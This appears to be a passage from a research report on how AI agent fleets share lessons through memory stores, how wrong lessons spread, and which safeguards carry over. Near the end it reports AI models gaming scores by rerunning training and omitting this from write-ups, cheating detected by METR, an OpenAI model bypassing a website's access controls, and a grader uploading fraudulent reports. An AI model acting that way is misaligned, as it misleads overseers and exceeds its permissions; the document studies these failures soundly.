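The best-known version of the argument comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks. He said in 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) contrasts this with human education, which is slow because a student can only imitate what the teacher does.

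Digital copies can merge what they have learned directly. Each copy looks at different data and works out how it would like to change its weights. All of them then adopt the average change:

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Here θ stands for the weights that all N copies start with, and Δ₁ is the change to those weights that the first copy calculates. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way. A 50-word lesson is about 2,400 bits of plain text. Kalvapalle (2024) reports that this difference in sharing led Hinton to think digital intelligence is probably the better kind, and to start worrying about it.

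*What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) applies the idea to companies. A firm staffed by AIs could make any number of copies of its best engineer, or of an entire team that works well together. A central model could absorb what every copy had seen. AI workers don't retire, get tired or protect their own department, and Patel expects "perfect knowledge transfer" among them. An AI firm could in principle spread a habit to every worker overnight, without having to transfer leaders as the Opposing Force does.

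Patel was only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and the essay concerns future AIs that can do almost any human job. Hinton's mechanism already works, but it operates during training. Plain averaging also weakens the effect of rare experience, since a change that comes from only one copy in a thousand shrinks to a thousandth of its size unless the developer compensates.

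Agents in use today mostly share text. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, nothing outlasts a session unless a developer attaches a memory store. Even then, one instance's lesson helps the others only if that instance records it well and the others use it.

### Which human problems disappear?

| Why people don't use lessons | What happens in an AI fleet |
|---|---|
| They have no time to report, or fear looking incompetent | Mostly disappears, since software can log every run |
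| They forget to search, or don't know the store exists | Disappears if software retrieves lessons automatically |
| Reading takes too long | Becomes a computing cost |
| Experienced staff leave | Changes form, since an operator may replace the whole model at once |
| Units have no reason to help each other | Moves to the users and companies that own the agents' experience |
| The right lesson is hard to find | Remains |
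| It is unclear whether a lesson fits the case | Remains |
| Nobody has to fix the underlying fault | Remains |

The gains in the first two rows are large. Many NASA managers had never heard of the agency's lessons system. Agents need not have this problem, because software can put entries from memory directly into their context.

Finding the right entry is harder. Software usually picks lessons whose wording or original task resembles the current task, which doesn't guarantee that they apply. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that many lessons that seemed to improve results contained unsafe shortcuts or were stated too broadly. Engineers searching old reports also have difficulty telling which lessons apply.

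### What IBM learned from agents that keep notes

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system that IBM has built into its products. They had read hundreds of records of agents at work and found that the agents rarely failed for lack of knowledge. An agent would know how to request a list but stop after the first page, or would pick the wrong person from a user's contacts. These mistakes kept recurring, so a written reminder might prevent them.

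The agent first works through a set of practice tasks. After each one, the same model reads the record and writes one to three short lessons. An outside check, not the model, determines whether the run succeeded. The software then groups similar lessons, and the model merges them only if following one would amount to following the other. Each guideline includes a count of the lessons it came from. The Navy's database had no such count because it left out repeats. For DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, 147 runs produced 290 lessons, which were merged into 191 guidelines. Of those guidelines, 144 came from a single lesson each.

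The team tested the guidelines on 168 new tasks (164 for Gemma) in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping. Each model received only its own guidelines:

| Model | Tasks completed without guidelines | With all its guidelines | Number of guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 191 |
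| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 199 |

Some of these differences could be luck. When the team repeated identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure. If each switch was equally likely to go either way, the totals of two identical runs would typically differ by √32, or about 5.7 tasks. DeepSeek's gain of 16 tasks was nearly three times that, while GPT-5.5's gain was only about five tasks.

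The team mainly concludes that the right amount of memory depends on the model. DeepSeek's score rose with each increase from 12 to 19, 47 and then 191 guidelines. The much weaker gpt-oss-120b did best with about 29 selected guidelines, completing 55.4 percent of tasks. A weak model plausibly loses track of a long list, but 29 guidelines beat 199 by only seven tasks. The team also chose the best of four settings on the same tasks it reports, so chance may have inflated the best score. There is better evidence that a strong model can use a long list, since GLM-5.3-Flash also improved with more guidelines in IBM's own agent. It completed 87.8 percent of tasks with no guidelines, 88.4 percent with 29 and 93.2 percent with 164, averaged over two runs of each.

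An agent can be given far more lessons at once than people can work on, which is probably the clearest advantage over people in any of the 2026 studies. The Opposing Force's commander picks two or three lessons per battle because soldiers can't work on more. DeepSeek had 191 lessons in its context at every step. They made each task use 78 percent more tokens, the units of text that determine the price, but the agent didn't need separate time to read them.

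### Short summaries lose most of the value

In its first version, IBM asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules, as a human editor might. The model wrote twelve that read well, but they raised DeepSeek's score by only 2.9 points, about 30 percent of the 9.5-point gain from the full set.

Jayaram and colleagues attribute the loss to the 144 one-off guidelines, which a summarizer drops because each came from only one lesson. Their figures only partly support this. The 47 guidelines based on at least two lessons gave a gain of 5.9 points on their own, so recurring lessons can account for more than half of the total gain. The twelve rules probably also lost details from recurring lessons.

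A guideline can recur and still be wrong. One popular guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the program's default was five. When it received five items, it concluded that it had reached the last page and missed the rest, failing a task it had passed without any guidelines. The team rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty.

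Several runs had led to the faulty rule, but one model had written all the lessons, so they were hardly independent. Jayaram and colleagues now think the most important thing their system lacks is some signal of a lesson's correctness or age, and they wouldn't run it unattended without one.

Their results also suggest that a guideline's similarity to a task is a poor predictor of whether it will help. The average similarity score was 0.463 for tasks that improved with retrieved guidelines and 0.468 for tasks that got worse.

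The guidelines helped most when an agent had almost succeeded without them. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, and an agent completes a scenario only if it passes every version of the task. With the guidelines, DeepSeek's completion rate on scenarios of medium difficulty rose from 62.5 to 93.8 percent, while gpt-oss-120b's rate on hard ones rose only from 4.8 to 9.5 percent. Szulanski found that a factory needs enough knowledge of its own to absorb another factory's practice, and agents seem to face the same limit.

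Automatic collection can also break without anyone noticing. An early 50-task test of memory in IBM's agent showed no significant effect, and the team later discovered that a bug had kept new lessons from being stored. After the fix, task completion with GPT-4.1 rose from 71.0 to 72.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Do agents use what the lessons say?

IBM compared agents that had guidelines with agents that had none, but did not include the equivalent of a placebo, which drug trials use because patients may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used something similar to a placebo, replacing parts of the agents' memory with damaged, irrelevant or meaningless text. It tested four existing memory systems with 13 models in nine environments.

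The systems store experience both as raw, step-by-step records of earlier successes and as condensed lessons. Agents usually did much worse when Zhao and colleagues removed or replaced the raw records, but removing or replacing the lessons often barely changed performance.

One of the systems, ReasoningBank, supplies only lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but agents did about as well with unrelated statements or strings of symbols in their place. An ordinary comparison of agents with and without memory would have made the gain look like a result of the lessons' advice. Larger models did better overall, but the gap between raw records and lessons remained.

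The researchers found three causes. Many lessons are too vague to help. For example, one lesson was to refine the search if the results kept being wrong, which a capable model would do anyway. Models also give much more weight to recent events in the current task than to stored advice. And they often already know enough to answer factual questions. In one test on such questions, an agent using Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 correctly with its real lessons and 64 when symbols replaced them. Irrelevant raw records made just as little difference in that test, so it is weak evidence about lessons in particular.

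Lessons can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, between 62 and 79 percent of these failures, depending on the website, occurred because a lesson distracted the agent from the user's request. Gemini-2.5-Flash more often relied on outdated assumptions or jumped to a conclusion. Jumping to a conclusion accounted for half of its failures on map tasks.

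These results don't show that agents generally ignore written lessons. One of the study's methods of damaging a lesson replaced only a few words, so an agent could still have followed most of the advice. IBM's faulty rule about pages clearly changed what the agent did, since the agent failed with one wording and recovered with another. That rule was about a specific action in a specific situation. Specific lessons may work much better than general advice, which would also help explain why IBM's twelve tidy rules achieved so little.

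Operators of a fleet will find it hard to tell when a lesson made no difference to an agent's work, because the agent's log records that the lesson was retrieved either way. By contrast, a NASA manager who ignored the database left no record of having used it. Operators can test whether lessons have an effect by occasionally swapping in an irrelevant one and checking whether the result changes.

Keeping the raw record beside the lesson should also help, but these systems keep raw records only of successes. Agents learn from failures only through condensed lessons, which are the form they use least reliably.

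### Learning from other people's agents

In the examples so far, each model learned from its own runs. The case for copies depends on one agent's experience helping another, which *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests with a system called ShareMem. Each user has a separate agent with its own private preferences and lessons. The system rewrites useful lessons to leave out personal details and merges them into a shared pool. When an agent starts a task, it receives up to five lessons from its own set and the pool combined, but it looks up preferences only in its own user's list.

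The researchers compared this with agents that had the same private memory but no shared pool. The scores below are for one of four models, Qwen 3.6-27B, and the last column covers all four:

| Test | No memory | Private memory | With sharing | Gain from sharing, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on real websites | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 | 2.4 to 4.1 points |
| Personal services such as travel and delivery | 7.0 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 1.3 to 2.5 points |
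| Coding to a user's rules | 2.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 0.2 to 2.9 points |

Sharing helped every model in every test, but the gains were small. In the second and third tests, most of the benefit of memory came from knowing the user's own preferences, which no other agent could have supplied.

The design of the website test also favored sharing. The researchers gave the examples from each website to one simulated user and the tasks on it to another, so no agent had its own experience of the site it was working on. Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3 when they distributed the examples so that agents had relevant experience of their own for about half the tasks, and it vanished when agents had such experience for nearly all of them. Inexperienced teams of consultants at Centra also had the most to gain from colleagues.

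A more serious limit is that the website examples were human demonstrations of the correct steps. When Hu and colleagues replaced them with records of the agent's own attempts, including mistakes, the score with sharing fell from 46.6 to 40.7 percent, and its lead over private memory shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. In another test, agents started with empty memories and learned only from their own runs that passed a quality threshold. With sharing, they scored between 37.8 and 39.0 percent, depending on the threshold, compared with about 36.9 percent for agents with no memory. A fleet that learns from its own runs is closer to these two cases than to the one with human demonstrations.

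Larger pools didn't reliably help either. In the coding test, one version could only add lessons, and it accumulated 462 to 493 shared entries. The normal version, which could also revise and delete them, kept 1 to 40 and scored higher in all three samples, by 1.2 to 6.6 points.

This seems to contradict IBM's finding that more guidelines are better, possibly because the two systems deliver lessons differently. IBM's system gave DeepSeek the entire list, while ShareMem gives its agents at most five entries, so near-copies can crowd out other lessons. The ShareMem version that only added lessons also generated them without access to the existing pool, so the pool's size may not fully explain the result. An operator can probably keep many different lessons, but should merge repeats before software selects from them.

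Shared memory, unlike private memory, can lead an agent to apply one user's preferences to another. Some agents did this in a version that also showed them other users' preferences, even though these were clearly labeled as belonging to other users. A check by another AI model confirmed the mistake in 235 of 6,809 failed service tasks. People can make the same mistake, for example when a consultant reuses a colleague's slides and leaves in the old client's name.

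### Can weak agents teach each other?

*CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied sharing among much weaker agents. They ran on Mistral-7b, a small model from 2023, and attempted puzzles and text games that take dozens of steps. A stronger model in the cloud read their records, wrote guidance and sent it to any agent working on a similar subgoal.

Average success across five sets of tasks rose from 3.0 percent for isolated agents to 6.5 percent with shared guidance. It reached 7.5 percent when a stronger agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo, joined and contributed its own experience. The gain from shared guidance depends on a single set of ten block-stacking puzzles, where success rose from 0 to 20 percent. That set alone added four points to the average, more than the overall 3.5-point gain. In a bartending task, success fell from 5.0 to 2.5 percent, and on three of the five sets the agents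 completed a smaller share of their subgoals than they had alone.

The isolated agents also had no help from the stronger cloud model, so some of the improvement may come from that help rather than from other agents' experience. The increase from 6.5 to 7.5 percent is a better test because the cloud model stayed the same, but one percentage point is very little in so small a study.

The agents acknowledged 71 percent of the guidance when it came from agents of equal ability, but only 40 percent once the stronger agent contributed. Wang and colleagues think the stronger agent's lessons were more abstract and so harder for a weak model to apply. Copies of one model would not have this gap because they share the same training, but many operators mix cheap and expensive models, and the weaker models in those fleets will have trouble applying the stronger models' lessons.

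### Anthropic's "dreaming"

Companies already sell this kind of memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can share, with a log of which agent and session each entry came from. In May 2026 the company added a process called dreaming. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a model reads an existing store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and new patterns added. The old store is unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Developers can also let the process update memory automatically.

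Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The agents had remembered such things as how to work around problems with particular file types. A completion rate can rise sixfold only if it starts at about 17 percent or lower, and Anthropic gives neither the starting rate nor the number of tasks. The result is plausible if one recurring obstacle had been blocking most of the work, but it is weak evidence that memory would help agents that already do well.

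When entries conflict, dreaming keeps the latest value. That is sensible for a client's address or a program's current settings. It is riskier for a conclusion about what caused a failure, because an instance that misread yesterday's error could replace a correct explanation recorded months earlier.

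## How do wrong lessons spread among AI agents?

When an agent misreads a failure and stores its explanation in shared memory, other agents act on that explanation, and agents then draw new lessons from those actions. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that wrong entries change what later agents do. But they tested only one agent or a handful at a time, so most claims about large fleets go beyond what anyone has measured.

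### The path of one wrong lesson

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes travel reservations. The rules forbid paying for a change with a travel certificate, but the agent tries it anyway and the payment fails. It decides that it took its steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The agent correctly observed that the payment failed but misjudged the cause, which in a human organization would be called superstitious learning. Its stored lesson still recommends the forbidden payment.

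Suppose another instance retrieves the advice for a customer who wants to move a flight. It tries the certificate, which is rejected, then reorders the steps and is rejected again. The customer then offers a gift card, which the rules allow, and the change goes through. The record now contains the lesson, the reordered steps and a completed task. A model searching such records for patterns could easily infer that reordering the steps works.

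### How closely do agents follow stored examples?

A wrong entry spreads only if later agents follow it. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often ignore condensed lessons but depend heavily on raw records of earlier runs. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied stores of such records. They found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following.

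They tested three agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each started with 100 to 180 records and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four different policies for adding new records:

| What the store kept | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
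| Every new run as well | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| New runs that an AI judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| New runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents performed worse when they kept every run than when they learned nothing new. For the third, the difference was three cases out of 1,200.

To test whether errors in the records were to blame, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples, and the improvement grew over time both when the store kept everything and when an AI judge chose what to keep. This is good evidence that the agent was copying mistakes, storing the results and copying them again.

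The bottom row of the table shows the best that selection can achieve, because it relies on the correct answers. An operator who already had those would have little need for the agent, so the AI judge is a more realistic test. The judge raised accuracy by more than 14 points on patient records but lowered it by 3.5 points on driving.

A poor judge also does damage when it decides which records to delete. Xiong and colleagues tried removing records that had repeatedly preceded bad results. When results were judged against correct answers, the deletions raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3 to 67.7 percent, but when the AI judge assessed them, the deletions lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

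Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes that could be copied, but experience-following also appeared in the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

### How an error can survive deletion

Suppose the operator of the reservations agent finds the advice about reordering and deletes it. The store still holds the runs in which agents followed it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how the error could come back, a process they call error reproduction:

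1. A model draws a rule from past runs, and the rule is wrong.
2. An agent retrieves the rule and acts on it.
3. The software stores a record of that run.
4. A model later draws a new rule from a batch of records that includes this one, and the new rule contains the same error.

The model in the last step doesn't need to see the original rule. The operator might find the advice about reordering back in the store a week later, in different words.

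Wang and colleagues break down the chance that one round of rule-writing adds a bad rule in this way:

P = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the batch of records includes a run made under a bad rule, α is the chance that the new rule is then bad too, and η is the chance that the system stores it. With invented values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, P is about 10 percent. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it can't show that errors build up in practice. It does show why deleting the original rule reduces P only slowly, since the old records remain and q falls only as newer ones outnumber them.

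The direct evidence for error reproduction is thin. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as bad if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often with it than without it. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. But agents retrieve rules about hard tasks mainly when they face hard tasks, so these rules will look bad even if they are sound. New rules drawn from those runs will also concern hard tasks and look bad for the same reason. Wang and colleagues say the pattern doesn't establish a cause, and they had no counts of the rules in each group.

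### Keeping the records but rebuilding the guidance

One remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores records of runs and their outcomes but never rules. For each new task, the software retrieves similar past runs and either shows them to the agent unchanged or has a model write guidance from them. This guidance can describe useful patterns of action, set out an overall plan or warn against past mistakes, and the software deletes it when the task ends.

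To choose among these four options, the software gives each one a score based on up to ten similar past tasks:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of past tasks the software looks at, and n is the number of those that used the option. The second term favors options that the software has rarely tried. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty if a model had to write guidance.

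In a constructed example, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The store holds three similar failures. One agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, another put a potato on the table before heating it, and a third searched the cupboards for a microwave that was already mentioned in the opening description. The model writes three warnings for this task because warnings have the highest score, and the software later discards them.

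This design can still pass on errors, because bad temporary guidance affects what the agent does and the record of that run stays in the store.

Wang and colleagues compared the designs using three open models on household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld), all simulated in text. Each agent learned over ten rounds of 50 tasks and then attempted tasks it had not practiced on. These are the average success rates across the three models:

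| Memory | Chores | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Stored rules | 73.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% |
| Stored rules and records | 70.2% | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| Records | 74.0% | 48.0% | 38.5% |
| Records with temporary guidance | 82.7% | 51.2% | 45.8% |

The paper's title is a bit too strong. Agents with stored rules did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. But adding stored rules to a store of records lowered average success from 53.5 to 49.3 percent. Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9 percent and used about as many model calls per task as records alone (9.3 versus 9.5).

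A second experiment changed only whether the software discarded the guidance after a task or stored it for later use. When the software stored it, Llama-4-Scout's success rate fell from 54.7 to 26.7 percent on chores and from 46.3 to 34.0 percent on shopping. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next lost 3.3 points on chores and 6.7 on shopping.

Stored rules hurt in these tests, but reproduced errors may not be the main reason. In one test, GPT-5.5 screened every new rule before it was stored. Screening raised the shopping success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7 to 46.0 percent, but adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. If the screening removed most of the false rules, something else must explain much of that drop. Perhaps agents applied sound rules to tasks they didn't fit, or the extra text distracted them.

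A test with deliberately wrong rules suggests the same thing. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, the simulation that IBM had used, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 percent of the time without rules, 40 percent with useful rules and 20 percent with wrong ones. It completed about one task fewer with the wrong rules than with none. An agent may be able to ignore advice that obviously fails, but the test was too small to show whether the wrong rules did modest harm or none.

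### Agents that confirm their own mistakes

Anti-Persistence avoids storing lessons, while Zhu and colleagues try to stop wrong ones from entering the store. They focus on what they call the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores it as the right approach. The advice to reorder the steps and retry the certificate is an example, but an accurate note that the payment failed is not. The term also excludes errors that first appear when a model writes up the lesson.

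The Execute-Distill-Verify method uses three different models. Two attempt the same task separately, twice each. The third compares all four runs and proposes one to three lessons. The first two then review each proposal against the evidence, and the system stores a lesson only if both approve. Disagreement between the runs can reveal a mistake that a single agent would have attributed to something else. For example, if an agent pays by gift card and succeeds in one run, it is harder to blame another run's failure on the order of the steps.

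They tested the resulting lessons on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. On tasks that had played no part in writing the lessons, the average success rates were:

| How the lessons were made | Success |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 76.4% |
| One agent reflects on its own run | 76.5% |
| One model compares four of its own runs | 81.1% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 85.1% |

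Lessons an agent drew only from its own run were practically worthless on new tasks. Comparing several runs helped a good deal, even when the same model produced them all.

Human annotators also checked stored lessons from shop tasks on which at least one run had failed. They found that 22 percent of the lessons from simple self-reflection endorsed a mistake, versus 11 percent when one model compared four runs and 5 percent with Execute-Distill-Verify. The annotators didn't know which method had produced which lesson. Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of lessons, so the precision of these rates is hard to judge.

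Requiring unanimous approval raised the share of correct lessons in the store from 80.0 to 96.5 percent, but it also rejected 18 percent of the correct proposals. The reviewers reread existing evidence but never tried a lesson out, so they did only half of what validation requires. They also saw previously stored lessons in the same block of text as the official rules, so an old error could influence the check on a new lesson.

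### What happens when someone removes or corrects the lesson

Zhu and colleagues also tested directly whether wrong lessons cause mistakes. They picked new shop tasks for which the software retrieved a lesson that annotators had confirmed as wrong, and ran them under three conditions with everything else unchanged:

| Condition | Runs that repeated the mistake | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
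| Wrong lesson kept | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Wrong lesson removed | 18 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Wrong lesson corrected | 12 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

This is the clearest evidence that a stored error can affect later work, because only the lesson changed. The effect is probably larger here than in ordinary use, since the tasks were chosen from those where an agent had retrieved a wrong lesson. The 60 runs may also include repeats of the same few tasks.

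Even without the lesson, the agent made the same mistake in 18 runs. The model evidently tended to make it, which is presumably how the lesson came about. Deleting the lesson leaves that tendency in place, but a correction can counteract it.

The first row also shows how records can appear to support a wrong lesson. Agents that had it still completed 24 tasks, and some memory systems would count those in its favor. The version of a system called AutoRefine that Wang and colleagues tested scores each lesson like this:

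score = (successes / uses) × ln(1 + uses)

A wrong lesson with 24 successes in 60 uses scores 1.64. A good lesson with four successes in five uses scores 1.43, so the system would prune the good one first. The formula leaves out how often agents succeed without a lesson, and in this case they succeeded more often without the wrong one. Several runs had also supported IBM's popular but faulty rule about pages of results.

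### Why agents' own reports are weak evidence

Many memory systems rely on a model's account of what happened in a run. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how misleading such an account can be. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of that method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Fable's technique didn't improve performance at all.

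Both write-ups nevertheless implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable's working notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also presented ideas as new even though they drew on existing work.

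According to Owen and Bye, the problem with the write-ups was what they left out, not anything directly untrue. A reviewer who checked each sentence might therefore approve them, and a lesson such as "this technique improves training" could enter a shared memory. The reruns were visible in the records of the work itself. The test covered only two models and one task, so it shows that models can produce such write-ups but not how often they do. Recorded outcomes can also mislead, because a model may have cheated to get a success. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup.

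Whether other reports can correct a wrong one depends on why it is wrong. The reservations agent made an honest error, and an instance that saw different evidence might have contradicted it. But a model whose training rewarded reports that looked successful will tend to err in the same direction each time. Averaging 1,000 independent reports shrinks random error by a factor of about 32 but doesn't reduce a shared bias. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably a case of gaming the score, but they can't tell how much was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Outsiders may also plant false lessons in a shared memory, so access to it is a security matter.

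### Correlated error in a fleet

Correlated error doesn't have to raise the average number of mistakes in a fleet, but it makes that number much less predictable. If N instances each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ] )

If 1,000 instances each fail 5 percent of the time, 50 fail on average. If their failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 7, and an operator can expect between 36 and 64 failures nearly every time. If ρ, the correlation between any two instances' failures, is 0.2 (an invented figure), the standard deviation is about 98. Most batches would then have few failures, and an occasional one would have hundreds.

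Review is also weaker when reviewers' mistakes are correlated. In the tests of Execute-Distill-Verify, one reviewer approved 40 percent of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32 percent. If their mistakes were independent, about 13 percent of the wrong lessons would pass both reviewers. If the second reviewer missed only errors that the first also missed, 32 percent would pass both, and the first reviewer would add no protection. In fact 12 percent passed both, so these two reviewers, which ran on different models, seem to have made nearly independent mistakes. This is slight evidence, however, because the reported percentages would fit a pool of only 25 wrong lessons.

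Nobody has reported the same figure for two copies of one model, the case that matters most for an AI fleet. The nearest comparison is success on the shop tasks. In Execute-Distill-Verify, success was between 86.6 and 87.1 percent when a single model filled all the roles, depending on the model, and 88.6 percent with mixed models. One would expect a larger gap if copies shared most of their blind spots, but the agents had already seen these tasks while writing the lessons, and success rates measure shared errors only indirectly. Zhu and colleagues warn that different models may share errors too.

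The experiments are also far smaller than the fleets people envision. Xiong and colleagues followed one agent at a time through a few thousand tasks, and Wang and colleagues gave each agent 500 practice runs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Researchers have measured that agents copy errors from their own stores, and that removing or correcting a wrong lesson reduces a particular mistake. Predictions that errors would spread through thousands of instances writing to one store at the same time, and estimates of how fast, are extrapolations.

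In a large fleet, a popular wrong lesson would reach more instances before anyone noticed it was wrong. But the fleet would also produce enough runs in a day to show that the lesson does harm, provided that some instances were working without it for comparison.

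## Which safeguards against wrong lessons carry over to AI fleets?

A fleet that does thousands of tasks a day can soon produce enough results to show that a lesson is wrong, but somebody has to compare them. Human organizations have developed several safeguards against wrong lessons, though many of these also slow down the right ones. All have some counterpart for AI agents, and software makes some of them much easier to apply. Independent review is the least certain to carry over, because an operator who asks a copy of the same model for a second opinion may get the same answer.

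### Independent validation

At Xerox, experienced colleagues checked each repair tip before other technicians saw it. They knew the machines from their own work, so they could spot mistakes the writer had missed. The obvious counterpart in an AI fleet is a second instance that reviews each proposed lesson.

A review can catch nearly every false lesson and still let through a lot of bad advice. Suppose a fleet proposes 1,000 lessons, of which only 100 are true. A test that passes 80 percent of true lessons and 5 percent of false ones accepts 80 true lessons and 45 false ones, so 36 percent of the accepted lessons are wrong. In general, the share of accepted lessons that are wrong is

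w = (1 − t)f / [ts + (1 − t)f]

where t is the share of proposals that are true, s is the share of true lessons that pass and f is the share of false lessons that pass. If half the proposals were true, the same test would leave only 6 percent wrong. Better proposals can therefore help as much as stricter reviews, which is a reason to compare several runs before writing a lesson, as Execute-Distill-Verify does.

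A second, fully independent test with the same pass rates would accept 64 of the 80 true lessons and about two of the 45 false ones. Only 3 percent of the remaining lessons would be wrong, although the fleet would also lose 16 more true ones. The benefit shrinks quickly if the reviewers share blind spots. In this table, the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in some cases and judges the rest independently:

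| Cases in which the second reviewer repeats the first verdict | True lessons accepted | False lessons accepted | Share of accepted lessons that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 2 | 3% |
| A quarter | 68 | 13 | 16% |
| Half | 72 | 24 | 25% |
| All | 80 | 45 | 36% |

Even if the reviewer repeats only a quarter of the verdicts, the share of wrong lessons rises nearly fivefold. Nobody has measured which row describes two copies of one model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which teams of instances of one model tended to write less safe software than one instance working alone. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another and a manager who reviewed everyone, each with ordinary and with safety-focused instructions. None of the six arrangements reliably closed the gap. The reviewers were checking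 code rather than lessons, and shared blind spots may not be why the reviews failed, but the result counts against relying on copies to review each other.

AI reviewers can also misbehave. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model grading the task marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. In October 2026, another OpenAI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

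A better check is to try the lesson and look at a result that no model has to judge, such as whether a payment went through, but this takes many trials. Detecting an improvement from 90 to 95 percent takes about 860 tasks, so testing 1,000 proposals separately would take about 860,000. Another model can review a proposal in perhaps a minute, so it makes sense to use that review to discard obvious mistakes and save full trials for lessons that many instances will use or that could do serious harm.

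### A record of source, scope and expiry date

NASA's directives have expiration dates, but people don't always review them in time. Software can enforce a date more strictly by blocking retrieval of an expired lesson.

AAIF's *Agent memory*, a developer guide from an industry foundation, says an entry may need to record its source, scope, author and date, whether anyone has verified it, and whether something newer has replaced it. It also advises keeping human-approved instructions separate from notes an agent has inferred. Otherwise a guess can gain authority just by staying in the store, or override an older, approved decision just by being newer.

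A good record doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it. The guide describes STALE, a test with 400 scenarios in which later events make a stored memory invalid without directly contradicting it. The best model scored 55.2 percent. Models sometimes recognized that a memory was out of date but didn't adjust what they did next. It is therefore safer for the software to remove an expired lesson from the context than to leave it there with a warning.

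The software needs checking too. Researchers who tested MemClaw, a working shared memory, found that its duplicate filter could reject an entry that contradicted an older one before the system could replace the older one, so the filter could block a correction.

In a fleet, a lesson should often expire when circumstances change rather than on a set date. A workaround for a payment tool should expire when the tool changes, which might be tomorrow or in three years. A lesson about a rare emergency may go unused for years and still be correct, so expiry should trigger a new test rather than automatic deletion.

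The source record should also show whether an instance had read a lesson in shared memory before reporting it, since a report made after reading the lesson is not independent evidence.

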